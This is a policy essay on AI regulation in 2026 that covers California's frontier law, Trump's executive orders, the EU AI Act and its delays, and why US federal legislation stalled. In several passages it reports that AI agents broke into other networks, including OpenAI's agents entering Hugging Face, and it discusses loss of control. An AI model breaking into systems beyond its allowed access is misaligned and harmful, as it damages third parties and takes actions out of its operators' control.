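The main binding rules for frontier developers came from California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025 and which took effect on 1 January 2026. Its strictest requirements apply to developers that have more than $500 million in annual revenue and train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. These developers must publish a plan for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks, publish a report with each new frontier model, and report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days. The act also protects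 whistleblowers. Companies can be fined up to $1 million per violation.

California lets AI companies set most of their own safety rules. A developer has to describe its safety tests and follow its own plan, but the state sets no level of risk at which the developer must hold a model back. Loss of control counts as a reportable incident only if it causes death or bodily injury, so if an AI agent broke into another company's network without hurting anyone, the incident might not be reportable under that clause. The $1 million fine is less than 0.2% of the annual revenue of any company large enough to face it.

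Other states had enacted laws on algorithmic discrimination, deepfakes and AI transparency, as Greenberg Traurig's *Trump Administration Issues Executive Order on National AI Policy Framework* (2025) notes. Some state laws had not yet taken effect. Colorado had postponed its law against algorithmic discrimination from February to the end of June 2026. New York's governor signed a frontier AI safety law in December 2025, but developers did not have to comply until 2027.

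Donald Trump, meanwhile, was trying to limit state regulation of AI. On 11 December 2025 he signed Executive Order 14365, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025). He argued in the order that 50 different sets of state rules made compliance harder, particularly for start-ups, and that Colorado's law might force AI models to give false results. He gave the attorney general 30 days to set up a task force solely to challenge state AI laws, and the commerce secretary 90 days to identify "onerous" ones. States with such laws could lose some federal broadband money, and agencies were to consider attaching similar conditions to other grants. Both deadlines had passed before Povaddo announced its survey.

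An executive order can't repeal a state law. Preemption, in which federal law stops states from making or enforcing their own rules, requires an act of Congress or some other valid federal law, and judges decide how far it applies. Unless a court ruled otherwise, a developer in California still had to obey the California act. But the threat to funding could discourage legislators in other states. Trump also asked his advisers to draft a federal law that would override conflicting state rules but exempt lawful ones on child safety, data centres and the states' own use of AI.

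America therefore had some rules for frontier AI in May 2026, though it was fair to call them weak. They came from one state, and the president was trying to remove rules of this kind without having a federal replacement.

### The order Trump called off and the one he signed

The US government's approach to frontier AI was voluntary testing, which began under Joe Biden. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) describes agreements under which major developers let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the federal standards agency, examine models before release. CAISI looks mainly for risks involving cyberattacks, biological threats and chemical weapons.

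Trump was due to sign an order on this subject on 21 May, 18 days after Povaddo's announcement, but called off the signing that day. FGS Global's *AI Policy Newsletter* (2026) quotes his concern about anything that might "get in the way" of the American lead over China. On 2 June he signed a revised version in private. According to LaCasse's *Unpacking the White House executive order on frontier AI, cybersecurity*, the two versions were almost the same, except that the time the government had to review a new model fell from 90 days to 30.

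The signed version is Executive Order 14409, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). Under it, the director of the National Security Agency uses a classified test of hacking ability to decide whether a model is a "covered frontier model". The developer may then choose whether to give the government access for up to 30 days before passing the model to other trusted partners. Trump specified that the section on this process does not authorise mandatory licensing or preclearance.

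The classified test covers only hacking. A model could make it much easier to build a biological weapon and still not meet the order's definition, although CAISI might catch the problem under its separate agreements. The order also sets no consequence for an alarming result. Officials can warn the developer, but the order gives them no new power to delay a release.

Trump gave officials 60 days, until 1 August, to design the voluntary framework. On 4 August, Forlini (2026) reported in Fortune that companies had come to Washington to review the current draft and that the White House had no plans to publish the framework. Publishing the hacking tests could help attackers, which is a good reason to keep them secret. But with the whole framework secret, outsiders can't tell what a participating developer has agreed to do.

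Critics thought Trump's order on voluntary AI testing offered mostly reassurance, according to Ars Technica's *Trump plan to test AI models has a problem* (2026), whose headline added that DOGE, the administration's cost-cutting programme, had gutted the federal security teams. The critics may underrate the appeal of voluntary testing, since a developer gains something from a free inspection by government hackers. Washington Examiner's *Trump signs AI order creating voluntary system for early government access* reports that Google and Microsoft had already agreed in May to give the government access to their models. But the developer that most needs inspecting may be in a hurry to release its model, and it can decline.

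Members of Congress had introduced dozens of AI bills by mid-September (Bullis, 2026, *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*), but they had passed no general AI law by early December.

### How the EU's AI Act works

The AI Act mostly regulates uses of AI. The European Commission's *AI Act* describes four levels of risk. The EU bans uses it considers a clear threat to people's safety, livelihoods or rights, such as social scoring. It allows high-risk uses, such as sorting job applications or scoring exams, if the supplier manages the risks, keeps records, allows for human oversight and shows before sale that the system complies. For limited-risk uses, the main duty is transparency, so a chatbot has to make clear that it isn't human. The Act creates no new duties for most other AI, such as spam filters.

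The level depends on the setting as well as the technology. An employer may not use AI to read its workers' emotions, except for medical or safety reasons. A shop may use similar software on its customers to choose which advertisements to show them, but it must put up a notice, and the software is classed as high-risk.

General-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT, don't fit this scheme because nobody knows in advance what people will use them for. The Commission's 2021 proposal had no chapter on them. The European Parliament and the member states' governments, acting through the Council of the EU, added one before the final law appeared in July 2024, according to the Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service updated in October 2026.

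Every provider of such a model must document it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data, with some exceptions for open-source models. Providers of models with "systemic risk" must also test them, reduce serious risks, protect them against theft and report serious incidents. The law presumes that a model carries systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ computing operations, a tenth of California's threshold.

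The Commission's AI Office supervises these providers, while national authorities supervise most other uses of AI. The maximum fine for breaking the rules on models is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, so a developer with a turnover of €10 billion could owe €300 million. For a banned practice, the maximum is €35 million or 7%. Fines this large would make ignoring the law expensive even for a very large company, while California's $1 million fine probably would not.

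### What applied in May, and what the EU postponed

| Rules | Original start | Start after the 2026 changes |
|---|---|---|
| Eight banned practices | 2 February 2025 | Unchanged |
| Duties for general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged |
| Commission's power to enforce those duties | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |
| Labelling of AI-generated content | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged, but 2 December 2026 for machine-readable marks from older systems |
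| Ban on sexual deepfakes and AI-generated child abuse material | None | 2 December 2026 |
| Stand-alone high-risk systems, such as CV sorters | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI inside products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

When Povaddo's respondents answered the survey, only the rules in the first two rows of the table applied. Model providers had duties, but EU lawmakers had given them a year to adapt before the Commission could investigate or fine them.

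At the time of Povaddo's announcement, the EU's rules for high-risk AI systems were due to start in three months, but people working on AI policy in Brussels could expect a delay because the Commission had proposed one in November 2025. The Parliament and the Council reached a provisional deal in the week after the announcement. They wanted to adopt it before 2 August, when the old rules would have started, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *AI Act*. The amending law, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force on 27 July, six days before that date, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. Until that week, a company selling CV-sorting software could not be certain whether it had to comply by 2 August or had another 16 months.

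One reason for the postponement was a lack of technical standards. A company that follows an official "harmonised standard" is legally presumed to comply with the matching part of the Act, which is much easier than working out what a phrase like "appropriate human oversight" requires. In May 2023, the Commission asked the European standards bodies to produce these standards by April 2025. They missed that deadline and a second one in August 2025. The first standard, on quality management, appeared in October 2026, and the others were still in development, according to the European Parliament.

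Waiting was sensible because the standards were missing. But the Commission and the standards bodies had caused much of the problem, so "too late" is a fair complaint about the high-risk rules. Marilena Raouna, the Cypriot minister who spoke for the Council, gave a different reason for the changes, calling them a step towards a more competitive Europe (Council of the European Union, 2026).

The Omnibus changed rules as well as dates. Employers must now take measures to help staff who work with AI understand it, but no longer have to ensure that they do. Lawmakers also narrowed the definition of a safety component, so fewer systems will count as high-risk, and reduced paperwork for smaller companies. But they added the ban on sexual deepfakes and gave the AI Office more systems to supervise. The EU kept its law, though someone who wanted stricter rules could reasonably be disappointed.

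National governments were slow too. Each was supposed to tell the Commission by August 2025 which authority would be its single contact point for market surveillance. By March 2026 only eight of the 27 had done so, according to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (2026), an article in the Chinese business outlet Yicai that cites the European Parliament's researchers. The ban on using AI to read workers' emotions had by then applied for over a year, but a worker whose employer broke it might not have known where to complain.

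### What the EU has enforced since August

On 2 August 2026 the European Commission gained the power to evaluate AI models, restrict their sale and fine their providers (Stan, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, 2026). The same day, Euronews' *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?* (2026) called Brussels the world's top AI regulator.

Less than two weeks earlier, OpenAI had disclosed that its agents broke into Hugging Face. Brando Benifei, who had steered the AI Act through the Parliament, complained that the EU had learned about the break-in from a company blog post, Yicai reports. Providers of the riskiest models had been required for almost a year to report serious incidents. It isn't clear that the break-in met the legal definition of a serious incident, which centres on serious harm to people, property, fundamental rights or vital services.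 If it did, OpenAI should have reported it, though the Commission had no power at the time to punish a failure to report. Otherwise, the definition leaves out the sort of event that a regulator would want to hear about early.

Mätzler, a lawyer who represents model providers, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. He had found the office very cooperative before August. The requests suggested to him that it now expected providers to have their documents ready. Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies*, dates the requests to 1 September and says they went to more than 30 recipients. The office also opened channels for complaints and for whistleblowers.

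On 11 September a journalist asked the Commission about the incidents involving OpenAI's agents. Its spokesman, Thomas Regnier, replied that "the AI Act is fully enforced" and that the Commission could even recall models in extreme cases (Cornelißen 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, citing AFP). Regnier was right about the Commission's powers over models, but the Act was not yet fully enforced, because its high-risk rules would not apply for more than a year.

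The Commission was also still writing its procedure for fines. *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock* (Rijo, 2026) reports that a draft from October 2026 would give it five years to fine a provider. Any of six investigative steps would restart that period, up to a limit of ten years. A company that broke the rules in late 2026 might therefore not learn its penalty until 2036. A long limit gives investigators time to work carefully, but it suits a field as fast-moving as AI rather badly, because the model could be obsolete long before the case ended.

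The complaint that Europe was not enforcing its rules on AI models was accurate in May but much weaker by December. However, requests for documents are an early step, and the Commission has not yet shown that it would restrict a popular model against its developer's wishes.

### The United Kingdom

Britain left AI to existing regulators, such as those for medicines and finance, and had no equivalent of the AI Act or California's law. The government's AI Security Institute tests frontier models but depends on developers' cooperation. In July 2024 the new Labour government said it would seek to place legal requirements on developers of the most powerful models, but by May 2026 it had not introduced a bill to do so.

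If Povaddo's survey included any British respondents, they had much the same grounds for complaint as Americans. The British government had expert testers and had promised a law, but developers could refuse to cooperate without breaking any rule. Some British companies did have binding duties, because those that sell AI systems in the EU have to follow the AI Act there.

### What the UN's scientists concluded

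The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026), published in July, is the closest thing to an independent assessment. It found that AI's capabilities were advancing faster than anyone's ability to measure or govern them, and that traditional policymaking "has not been able to keep pace". The General Assembly set up the panel in 2025. Its 40 members come from around the world and serve in a personal capacity, and its co-chairs are Yoshua Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa.

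The panel members describe an "evidence dilemma" in which governments need evidence before they make costly decisions, but may get it too late to act. The EU published the AI Act in July 2024 but could not enforce its rules on AI models until about 25 months later. If the length of the tasks that AI systems can complete kept doubling every seven months, it grew about twelvefold in that time.

They also found that dozens of tools for governing AI, such as ethics and human-rights instruments, were already in use, but that these were fragmented and rarely measured what happened in the real world. Most countries, including many rich ones, lacked the expertise to assess a frontier model. Without that expertise in government, a law that requires safety testing does little good, because officials can't tell whether the tests are sound.

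This supports Povaddo's respondents in a general way, but the panel was asked to assess evidence without recommending policies, and it did not rate the United States or the EU. Its remark about keeping pace comes straight after figures on ChatGPT's growth to 100 million users in two months. Fast adoption alone doesn't prove that the law has failed, because existing laws, such as fraud statutes, cover a new tool from its first day. The finding on expertise is stronger evidence, since a government must be able to assess AI to supervise it. But that finding applies less to the US and the UK, which have specialist testing centres, than to most other countries. The press was blunter than the panel, with the headline *UN report says policymakers are struggling to keep up* (Moon, 2026).

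### Does existing law already cover the harms?

Some people think governments had done enough because most harmful uses of AI were already illegal. Trump relied on this idea in June when he ordered the attorney general to prioritize existing laws on identity fraud, computer intrusion and wire fraud when people use AI to break into computers. The argument is sound for ordinary crime, since a thief who asks an AI agent to steal passwords commits the same offence as one who steals them by hand.

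Existing law works less well when no human intended the crime. American law on computer intrusion generally requires that a person meant to gain access without permission, and prosecutors would struggle to show that anyone at OpenAI meant its agents to break into Hugging Face. The victim could sue for negligence, and the fear of lawsuits makes companies more careful. But a court can only make a company pay what it has. Frontier safety laws are meant for disasters that would cost more than the company is worth, where the threat of a lawsuit is a much weaker deterrent.

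Discrimination law has a different gap, which is the difficulty of proving a violation. Employers in the EU may not reject applicants because of their ethnic origin, whether a manager or a computer makes the choice. But an applicant rejected by CV-sorting software usually sees only the rejection. The European Commission says it is often impossible to find out why an AI system made a decision, and calls existing legislation "insufficient". The problem is real, though the Commission proposed the AI Act and can be expected to defend it. The Act's high-risk rules would require suppliers to keep records that an investigator could examine, but those rules have been delayed until December 2027.

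Lawmakers on both sides of the Atlantic have rejected the argument in the case of sexual deepfakes. Since 19 May 2026, the Take It Down Act has required American platforms to remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request, and the EU added its ban in the Omnibus. Trump doesn't fully accept the argument either, since he called for a federal AI standard in his December order, though a "minimally burdensome" one.

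### Do early rules lock in mistakes?

A government that regulates a young technology may guess wrong and then find the rule hard to remove. The AI Act partly supports this worry. If the EU had quickly passed the Commission's 2021 proposal, the law would have had no chapter on the general-purpose AI models that drew wide attention two years later. The Act's high-risk rules also depended on standards that did not exist when companies needed them.

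Both mistakes were fixable. Lawmakers added the chapter on general-purpose models before they passed the Act, and they needed only about eight months to turn a proposed delay into a law in force, which is quick for the EU.

However, they may not have fixed the right things. Raposo (2026) argues in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* that the AI Act overregulates and places excessive demands on high-risk systems, and that the Omnibus changes were "more cosmetic than real" because they delayed those demands without removing them. White & Case, whose lawyers advise companies on compliance, similarly concluded that the extra time does not materially reduce the work. Their agreement suggests that duties are easier to postpone than to repeal, as people who worry about early rules would predict, but it could also mean that most lawmakers still thought the duties were right.

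Rules for frontier developers are less likely to become outdated in this way. Both California and the EU require developers to assess serious risks and act on what they find, and neither prescribes a test that would be useless in two years. The computing thresholds may become outdated, because developers keep finding ways to get more capability from the same amount of computing, but regulators can change them fairly easily.

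### What compliance costs

The Commission estimates that complying with the AI Act adds €23,850 to €40,400 to the cost of certain high-risk systems (Mills, 2026, *EU AI Act High-Risk Deadline Extended to 2027*). For a start-up with one product and €500,000 in annual revenue, that is 5% to 8% of revenue, enough to make it hesitate to enter the market. A bank with 50 such systems and €10 billion in revenue would pay at most about €2 million, or 0.02% of revenue.

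The estimate may well be too low, because it comes from the institution that proposed the law and companies could not know the true cost while most of the standards were unfinished. Even so, it shows that the burden falls mainly on small companies, and the EU has partly responded by giving them simpler documentation and lower penalties. Companies that never build a high-risk system do not pay these costs.

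Trump's complaint about 50 sets of state rules is also partly right. A company that sells hiring software across America may have to pay lawyers to help it follow a different law in each state, and one federal rule would be cheaper. On frontier safety, though, developers faced only one state law in force in May 2026 and a second that would start in 2027. Few companies have the money to train a frontier model, and California's main duties apply only to those with revenue above $500 million. Those companies can afford to write a safety plan and report their accidents, and several published such plans before the law required it.

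## Why has wide agreement on regulation produced so little law?

People who agree that AI must be regulated can still disagree about which law to pass. Suppose 90 of the 100 US senators want a federal AI law, but half of them will vote only for one that overrides state rules and the other half only for one that leaves state rules alone. Most bills need 60 votes to get past a filibuster, so each version would fail with 45.

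Democrats generally wanted heavier regulation than Republicans, but lawmakers disagreed even within their own parties, according to *Congress faces AI test as debate explodes over industry regulation* (Touchberry, 2026). Since the EU did pass a law, these disagreements mainly help explain why the US has passed so little.

### Six kinds of rule

Disclosure is the mildest form of regulation. A developer must publish its safety plan and report accidents, but can still release whatever it likes. California and the EU already require this of frontier developers. Dario Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic, the AI company he runs, has long advocated compulsory risk assessments. Companies are less willing to share details. Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026) note in *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, a paper for the London think tank Chatham House,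 that developers treat training data, model designs and safety results as proprietary.

Mandatory testing means someone other than the developer checks the system. CISSM, a research centre at the University of Maryland, reports that 79% of Americans favoured requiring decision-making AI programs to pass a government test before use. Support was 84% among Republicans and 81% among Democrats. Senate negotiators wanted to let the government block the release of unsafe frontier models (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*), but the White House has kept testing voluntary.

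Under licensing, a developer needs permission to operate and can lose it. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, proposed a licensing agency to a Senate committee in 2023. Licensing gives a regulator more power than a single test does, because the regulator can act against a company that behaves badly between releases. But a slow or expensive application could keep new companies out. Donald Trump also stated in his June 2026 order that its testing process did not authorise mandatory licences.

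Liability law lets victims sue after the damage is done. According to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026), Republican senator Josh Hawley planned a bill to make technology companies liable for attacks by their AI agents, which put him at odds with much of his party and the White House. Amodei wants both liability and regulation. In a passage quoted in Mowshowitz's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), he argues that a company should pay when it fails to take reasonable care, and that obeying a safety law should not shield it from lawsuits. Under a reasonable-care standard, a developer that tested an agent carefully might owe nothing if the agent broke into a hospital's network, while a stricter law would still make the developer pay.

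A new agency could run any of these schemes, but Americans don't agree on who should be in charge. Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes a poll in which people could pick the three bodies they most trusted to regulate AI, and no option won a majority. Independent experts got 48%, a new federal agency 33%, and AI companies and an international organisation 21% each.

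A pause would temporarily stop developers from training more powerful systems. VandeHei and Allen (2026) report in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* that some employees of OpenAI and Anthropic want their companies to stop training new models entirely. Amodei considers a pause infeasible and undesirable. He thinks that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that its benefits are large, and that developers can build it safely.

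| Instrument | What it requires | Who backs it | Who opposes it, or why |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | Publish safety plans, report accidents | California, the EU, Anthropic | Companies guard commercial secrets |
| Mandatory testing | Let outsiders check a system, perhaps before release | Most Americans, Amodei, Senate negotiators | The White House prefers voluntary tests |
| Licensing | Get permission to operate | Altman in 2023 | Trump; it may keep out new companies |
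| Liability | Pay for harm, usually if careless | Hawley, Amodei | Much of Hawley's party |
| New agency | Answer to a specialist regulator | A third of Americans as one of three choices | More people trust independent experts |
| Pause | Stop training stronger models for a time | Some AI company employees | Amodei, Trump |

Lawmakers can combine most of these approaches, but supporters of one may dislike another. A senator who distrusts regulators may like liability because courts decide the cases. A company may accept government tests hoping that passing them will protect it from lawsuits, a protection Amodei rejects.

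### Few voters put AI near the top

Navigator Research, a progressive polling project, found in early October 2026 that 66% of Americans wanted more regulation of AI and 12% wanted less. But only 21% put AI among the five issues they most wanted the president and Congress to address, compared with 61% for inflation and the cost of living, 44% for jobs and the economy, and 41% for health care. At least 45% of Americans therefore wanted more regulation without counting AI among their top five issues, so a member of Congress who does nothing about AI risks losing few of their votes.

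This explanation was better in 2025 than it is now. AI's share rose from 7% in December 2025 to 11% in August 2026 and 16% in September. By October it was level with crime and taxes, which Congress does legislate on. But some of the 21% who want Congress to focus on AI may care mostly about jobs or electricity bills, not a safety law.

A law doesn't always need many voters to care about it. Congress passed the Take It Down Act on sexual deepfakes in 2025, when fewer than a tenth of Americans in Navigator's polls considered AI a priority. The act covered a narrow harm that hardly anyone would defend. A law on frontier AI would affect some of the world's most valuable companies, so its supporters need more pressure from voters to pass it.

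People have rarely used the official ways to apply that pressure. George Washington University's *New Study Shows Public Feedback On AI Is Highly Overlooked By Policymakers* (2025) presents research by Michael Moreno and Susan Ariel Aaronson on government consultations about AI in three countries. Australia received 510 submissions, the United States 326 and Colombia 73. The university says that fewer than 1% of citizens took part, but the share was far below 1%. The United States received about one submission per million people, and Australia, which had the highest rate of the three, received about 19 per million.

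The governments deserve much of the blame. The United States asked 52 technical sub-questions, and Colombia released its draft plan only two days before its consultation. Most submissions came from academics, companies and policy insiders, the kinds of people Povaddo surveys. Moreno and Aaronson found that the comments led to no clear changes in the United States or Colombia and only limited changes in Australia. Citizens who expected that result had little reason to answer the 52 sub-questions.

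### Washington or the states

Preemption of state AI laws has divided people who might otherwise support the same bill. In 2025, Republicans in Congress tried to use a budget bill to limit state AI rules for ten years. Lawmakers removed the proposal after it drew opposition from both parties, Government Technology reported. It included no federal safety law in exchange, so anyone who wanted AI regulated had a reason to oppose it.

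The Senate draft of September 2026 would impose a duty of care on AI companies, a legal obligation to take reasonable precautions, and let the government block unsafe models. In return, federal law would override state AI laws. Companies that sell in every state would gain a single set of rules, but Californians who like their state's existing law would have to trust Congress to write a better one and keep it up to date.

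Amodei would prefer a federal law that mainly sets minimum standards and leaves states free to go further in most areas. Mowshowitz, a blogger who writes about AI, agrees on frontier safety but would accept federal preemption of state law on ordinary matters such as content labels and deepfakes. Their position protects states that act faster than Congress, but it leaves out broad preemption, the main thing that sceptical companies and Republicans might want from a deal.

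The dispute is a convincing cause of the delay, but probably not enough to cause it alone. *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reports that the talks had stalled by 29 September and that it was unclear whether senators could introduce a joint bill before the November election. Around the same time, a Republican objection blocked an AI safety bill from the Democratic senator Mark Warner, according to *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection* (Belmore, 2026). The Senate can pass a bill quickly if nobody objects, and it still passed other legislation that year, including two of Warner's bills, on health care cybersecurity and the tax service.

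### The fear of losing to China

Trump's main argument against strict rules is that they would make the United States lose its lead. Al Jazeera's *Trump rejects combining US-China AI efforts* (2026) quotes him on 26 September, shortly after a summit with Xi Jinping, saying the country "is not going to be putting on brakes". He said people who wanted brakes were trying to stop American progress, and that a country in the lead should not open its technology to its rival.

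The worry is basically sound. If a country that slows down loses its lead whenever its rival keeps going, each may race even though both would prefer to slow down together. An agreement could solve this, but only if each side can check that the other is keeping it. Wilkinson and colleagues argue that China can't accept inspections that give outsiders access to confidential model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), and that the United States sees no reason to bind its own industry by treaty.

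American voters don't agree on how to regulate AI either. Fox News (2026) found in May that 51% of registered voters wanted the United States to coordinate with other countries on regulation and 49% wanted it to act independently. Six in ten Democrats favoured coordination, and six in ten Republicans favoured independence.

Fear of China is a much better argument against a pause than against disclosure. A developer can publish a safety plan without delaying a model, and reporting a break-in doesn't give a company's technology to Beijing. Amodei draws the opposite conclusion from the American lead, which he thinks is large enough to allow time for reasonable precautions. Trump would answer that nobody knows how much time the United States can lose and still stay ahead. Amodei also wants to keep the export controls that limit China's access to advanced chips.

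### Lobbying and expertise

Companies spend heavily to influence technology law. Wilkinson and colleagues cite a report that the digital industry's spending on lobbying in Brussels grew by more than 50% in four years, to $175 million in 2025. They also write that France and Germany, worried about competitiveness, successfully pressed to weaken the AI Act's requirements for the models behind general-purpose systems.

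The spending figure measures the industry's effort rather than its results. It covers every digital issue, including privacy and competition, and doesn't measure lobbying in Washington. The EU adopted the AI Act while this spending was rising, so lobbying didn't prevent the European rules, though it probably weakened and delayed them. Missing technical standards also contributed to the 2026 delay.

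In the United States, AI companies have taken different positions in their lobbying, and their leaders may not be very persuasive. *Washington's message to AI execs* (Curi, 2026) reports that by October 2026 lawmakers had come to see AI leaders as a political liability.

Governments also lack people who understand the technology. Wilkinson and colleagues note that most regulators rely on what developers tell them, because they lack the computing power to test frontier models and can't hire enough technical staff. By their account, the £100 million Britain promised its AI Safety Institute over two years is less than major labs spend in a week. The comparison is a little unfair, since a regulator doesn't need a developer's budget to inspect its work. But regulators do need staff who understand how AI systems fail, and those people can earn far more at the companies they would inspect.

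Lack of expertise explains poor enforcement better than it explains the absence of a law. Congress could require developers to hire independent auditors, much as listed companies have to, without first employing hundreds of AI researchers. A related difficulty is that AI changes faster than lawmakers act. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares political institutions to Treebeard, the tree-like creature in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a whole day to greet another tree. If lawmakers take two years to agree on a bill, it may describe systems nobody uses any more.

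### Amodei, Sacks and Trump

The autumn of 2026 was a good test of these explanations, because the leading developers themselves asked for rules. On 12 September, Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI had been advancing extremely fast since about the summer and that developers should slow down so that work on preventing risks could keep up. Altman agreed within hours, and Elon Musk also supported the general idea.

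Trump answered the next day. *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (Superville and Tang, 2026) reports that he accepted there could be guardrails but named none, and that he blamed "negative forces" for raising dangers he said would not happen. He also argued that winning the race would help to deal with the risks. That could be true of some risks, such as a hostile government's use of AI, but it is less convincing for loss of control, since an American system can escape its operators too. Later that month he compared the warnings to climate change and other supposed "hoaxes", a comparison that did not explain the break-ins AI agents had carried out over the summer.

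Instead of a law, Trump and six AI companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House on 29 September. It covers internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Vice President JD Vance praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies over regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*).

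On 30 November Amodei published an outline for legislation with five parts:

- Developers would have to assess the risks of their models.
- Outsiders would test the models and audit the companies.
- Independent evaluators would work inside the labs, with access like that of employees.
- A developer would wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to help build the next one.
- The government could block training or releases.

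The waiting period is meant to stop AI systems from improving their successors faster than people can check them. Amodei had already let evaluators into Anthropic and delayed the first stage of training its next model by six weeks. He argues that a law is needed because a careful company can't make its rivals wait: "The only way to ensure universal compliance is to mandate it in law."

David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council on science and technology, called the plan "regulatory capture". He meant that large companies can afford to comply with such rules and start-ups can't. The cost of complying with the EU's AI Act is also a heavier burden for start-ups than for large companies. Sacks added that the plan makes no sense for the many small custom models that businesses build for their own use.

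He is right about fixed costs, but lawmakers can exempt small companies from the strictest duties, as California did. The harder problem is that some small models may be dangerous. VandeHei and Allen note that safety advocates worry about models that anyone can download and alter, because users can remove the safeguards. An exemption that protects start-ups could therefore also exempt some of the systems that most need checking.

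The charge of regulatory capture does not fit the waiting period well. Suppose the leading lab and a rival each build a new model every six months, and the rival is one model behind. If the law covered only the leader, and the leader did nothing useful during a 90-day wait, its cycle would grow to nine months. In 18 months the leader would build two models and the rival three, so the rival would catch up. A law that covered both labs would not give the rival this advantage, but it would hardly help the leader either.

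People who want strong regulation distrust Amodei for a different reason. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, a response to the September essay, Karpf (2026) agreed that commercial incentives drive a race to the bottom, but pointed out that Anthropic was winning that race and preparing to sell shares to the public. He objected to letting the industry police itself. The November outline partly addresses this objection because it would give the government the final decision. But Anthropic would still have unusual influence over rules that it had proposed and understood better than the officials enforcing them.

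VandeHei and Allen noted that eleven weeks after the first essay, Congress had passed no new law. That is a very short time for a legislature, particularly with an election in the middle, but the episode still makes it hard to blame the delay simply on united industry opposition. The president's opposition looks more important. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) linked the lack of consensus in Congress to his stance. If he vetoed a bill, its supporters would need two-thirds of both chambers to override him, and many Republican voters who want regulation also support him.

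### Would a crisis break the deadlock?

Wilkinson and colleagues argue that binding international rules on AI may become possible only when the consequences of doing nothing are too serious to ignore. After the 1986 Chernobyl nuclear disaster, governments agreed on conventions that Cold War tensions had blocked, and after the financial crisis of 2007–08 they set stricter rules for banks. A sufficiently visible disaster draws attention and weakens those who could normally veto a response. For AI, such a disaster might be a cascade of failures in financial markets or the loss of control over a powerful system.

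The paper recommends preparing now rather than waiting for this to happen, because the opportunity will pass as attention moves on. Governments could have draft treaties ready to sign, agree in advance on which risks are unacceptable, and give their AI safety institutes formal emergency powers. The United States and China took a small step of this kind in September, when the White House announced a hotline for reporting AI incidents.

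Crises don't reliably produce good rules, as Wilkinson and colleagues themselves say, and they describe the response to Covid-19 as disjointed. Frightened governments may also regulate the wrong thing. Governments adopted a convention on early notification of accidents within five months of Chernobyl, but they didn't adopt a general convention on nuclear safety until 1994.

A crisis could also make cooperation harder. If a cyberattack by an AI agent shut down American hospitals and officials suspected China, Congress would probably spend more on AI weapons before it considered a treaty. Even without a suspect, people can disagree about what an incident means. The break-in at Hugging Face convinced some people that AI was escaping control, but others could call it a badly designed test. Essays and a voluntary accord followed, but the incident hasn't led to a binding federal law.

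Finally, the first serious AI disaster might be too large to learn from. Chernobyl was terrible, but governments could still write conventions afterward. Anyone who takes the risk of extinction seriously can't rely on a disaster to prompt regulation.

The argument is more persuasive for treaties than for national law. The EU adopted the AI Act and California passed its frontier law without a catastrophe. Garekar (2026), in *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*, judged that major federal legislation was unlikely before a major incident. But a new president or a different Congress could also change that.

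### How much does opinion move lawmakers?

American politics favours leaving things as they are, even when most people want a change. Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page's *Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014) compared public opinion on 1,779 proposed policies from 1981 to 2002 with what the government did within about four years. When 80% of the public wanted a change, it happened only about 43% of the time. So it isn't surprising that support for AI regulation had not produced a general federal law by the end of 2026.

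Gilens and Page also found that average citizens had almost no influence once they accounted for the preferences of rich people and interest groups. Other political scientists dispute how important this finding is. Alexander Branham, Stuart Soroka and Christopher Wlezien, in *When Do the Rich Win?* (2017), found that rich and middle-income people agreed on about 90% of the proposals Gilens and Page had studied. When they disagreed, the rich got their way only 53% of the time. Middle-income people often get what they want, but because the rich usually want the same thing, it is hard to tell whether lawmakers are listening to them.

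Expert opinion may influence policy more than public opinion does. In *Who Influences U.S. Foreign Policy?* (2005), Lawrence Jacobs and Page compared officials' views with those of business leaders, experts, labour leaders and the public. Business leaders appeared to have the most influence, followed by experts, while the public had much less. If the same is true of AI regulation, agreement among Povaddo's respondents would matter more than similar agreement among the public. But the study covers foreign policy and predates the current AI debate. Experts and officials may also agree because they read the same reports or because business has persuaded both.

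In *Lobbying and Policy Change* (2009), Frank Baumgartner and colleagues followed 98 policy issues in Washington and found that the side with more resources did not reliably win. People defending existing policy had the advantage, because they only had to block a proposal at one stage, while its supporters had to succeed at every stage. Opponents of a federal AI law had the same advantage in 2026.

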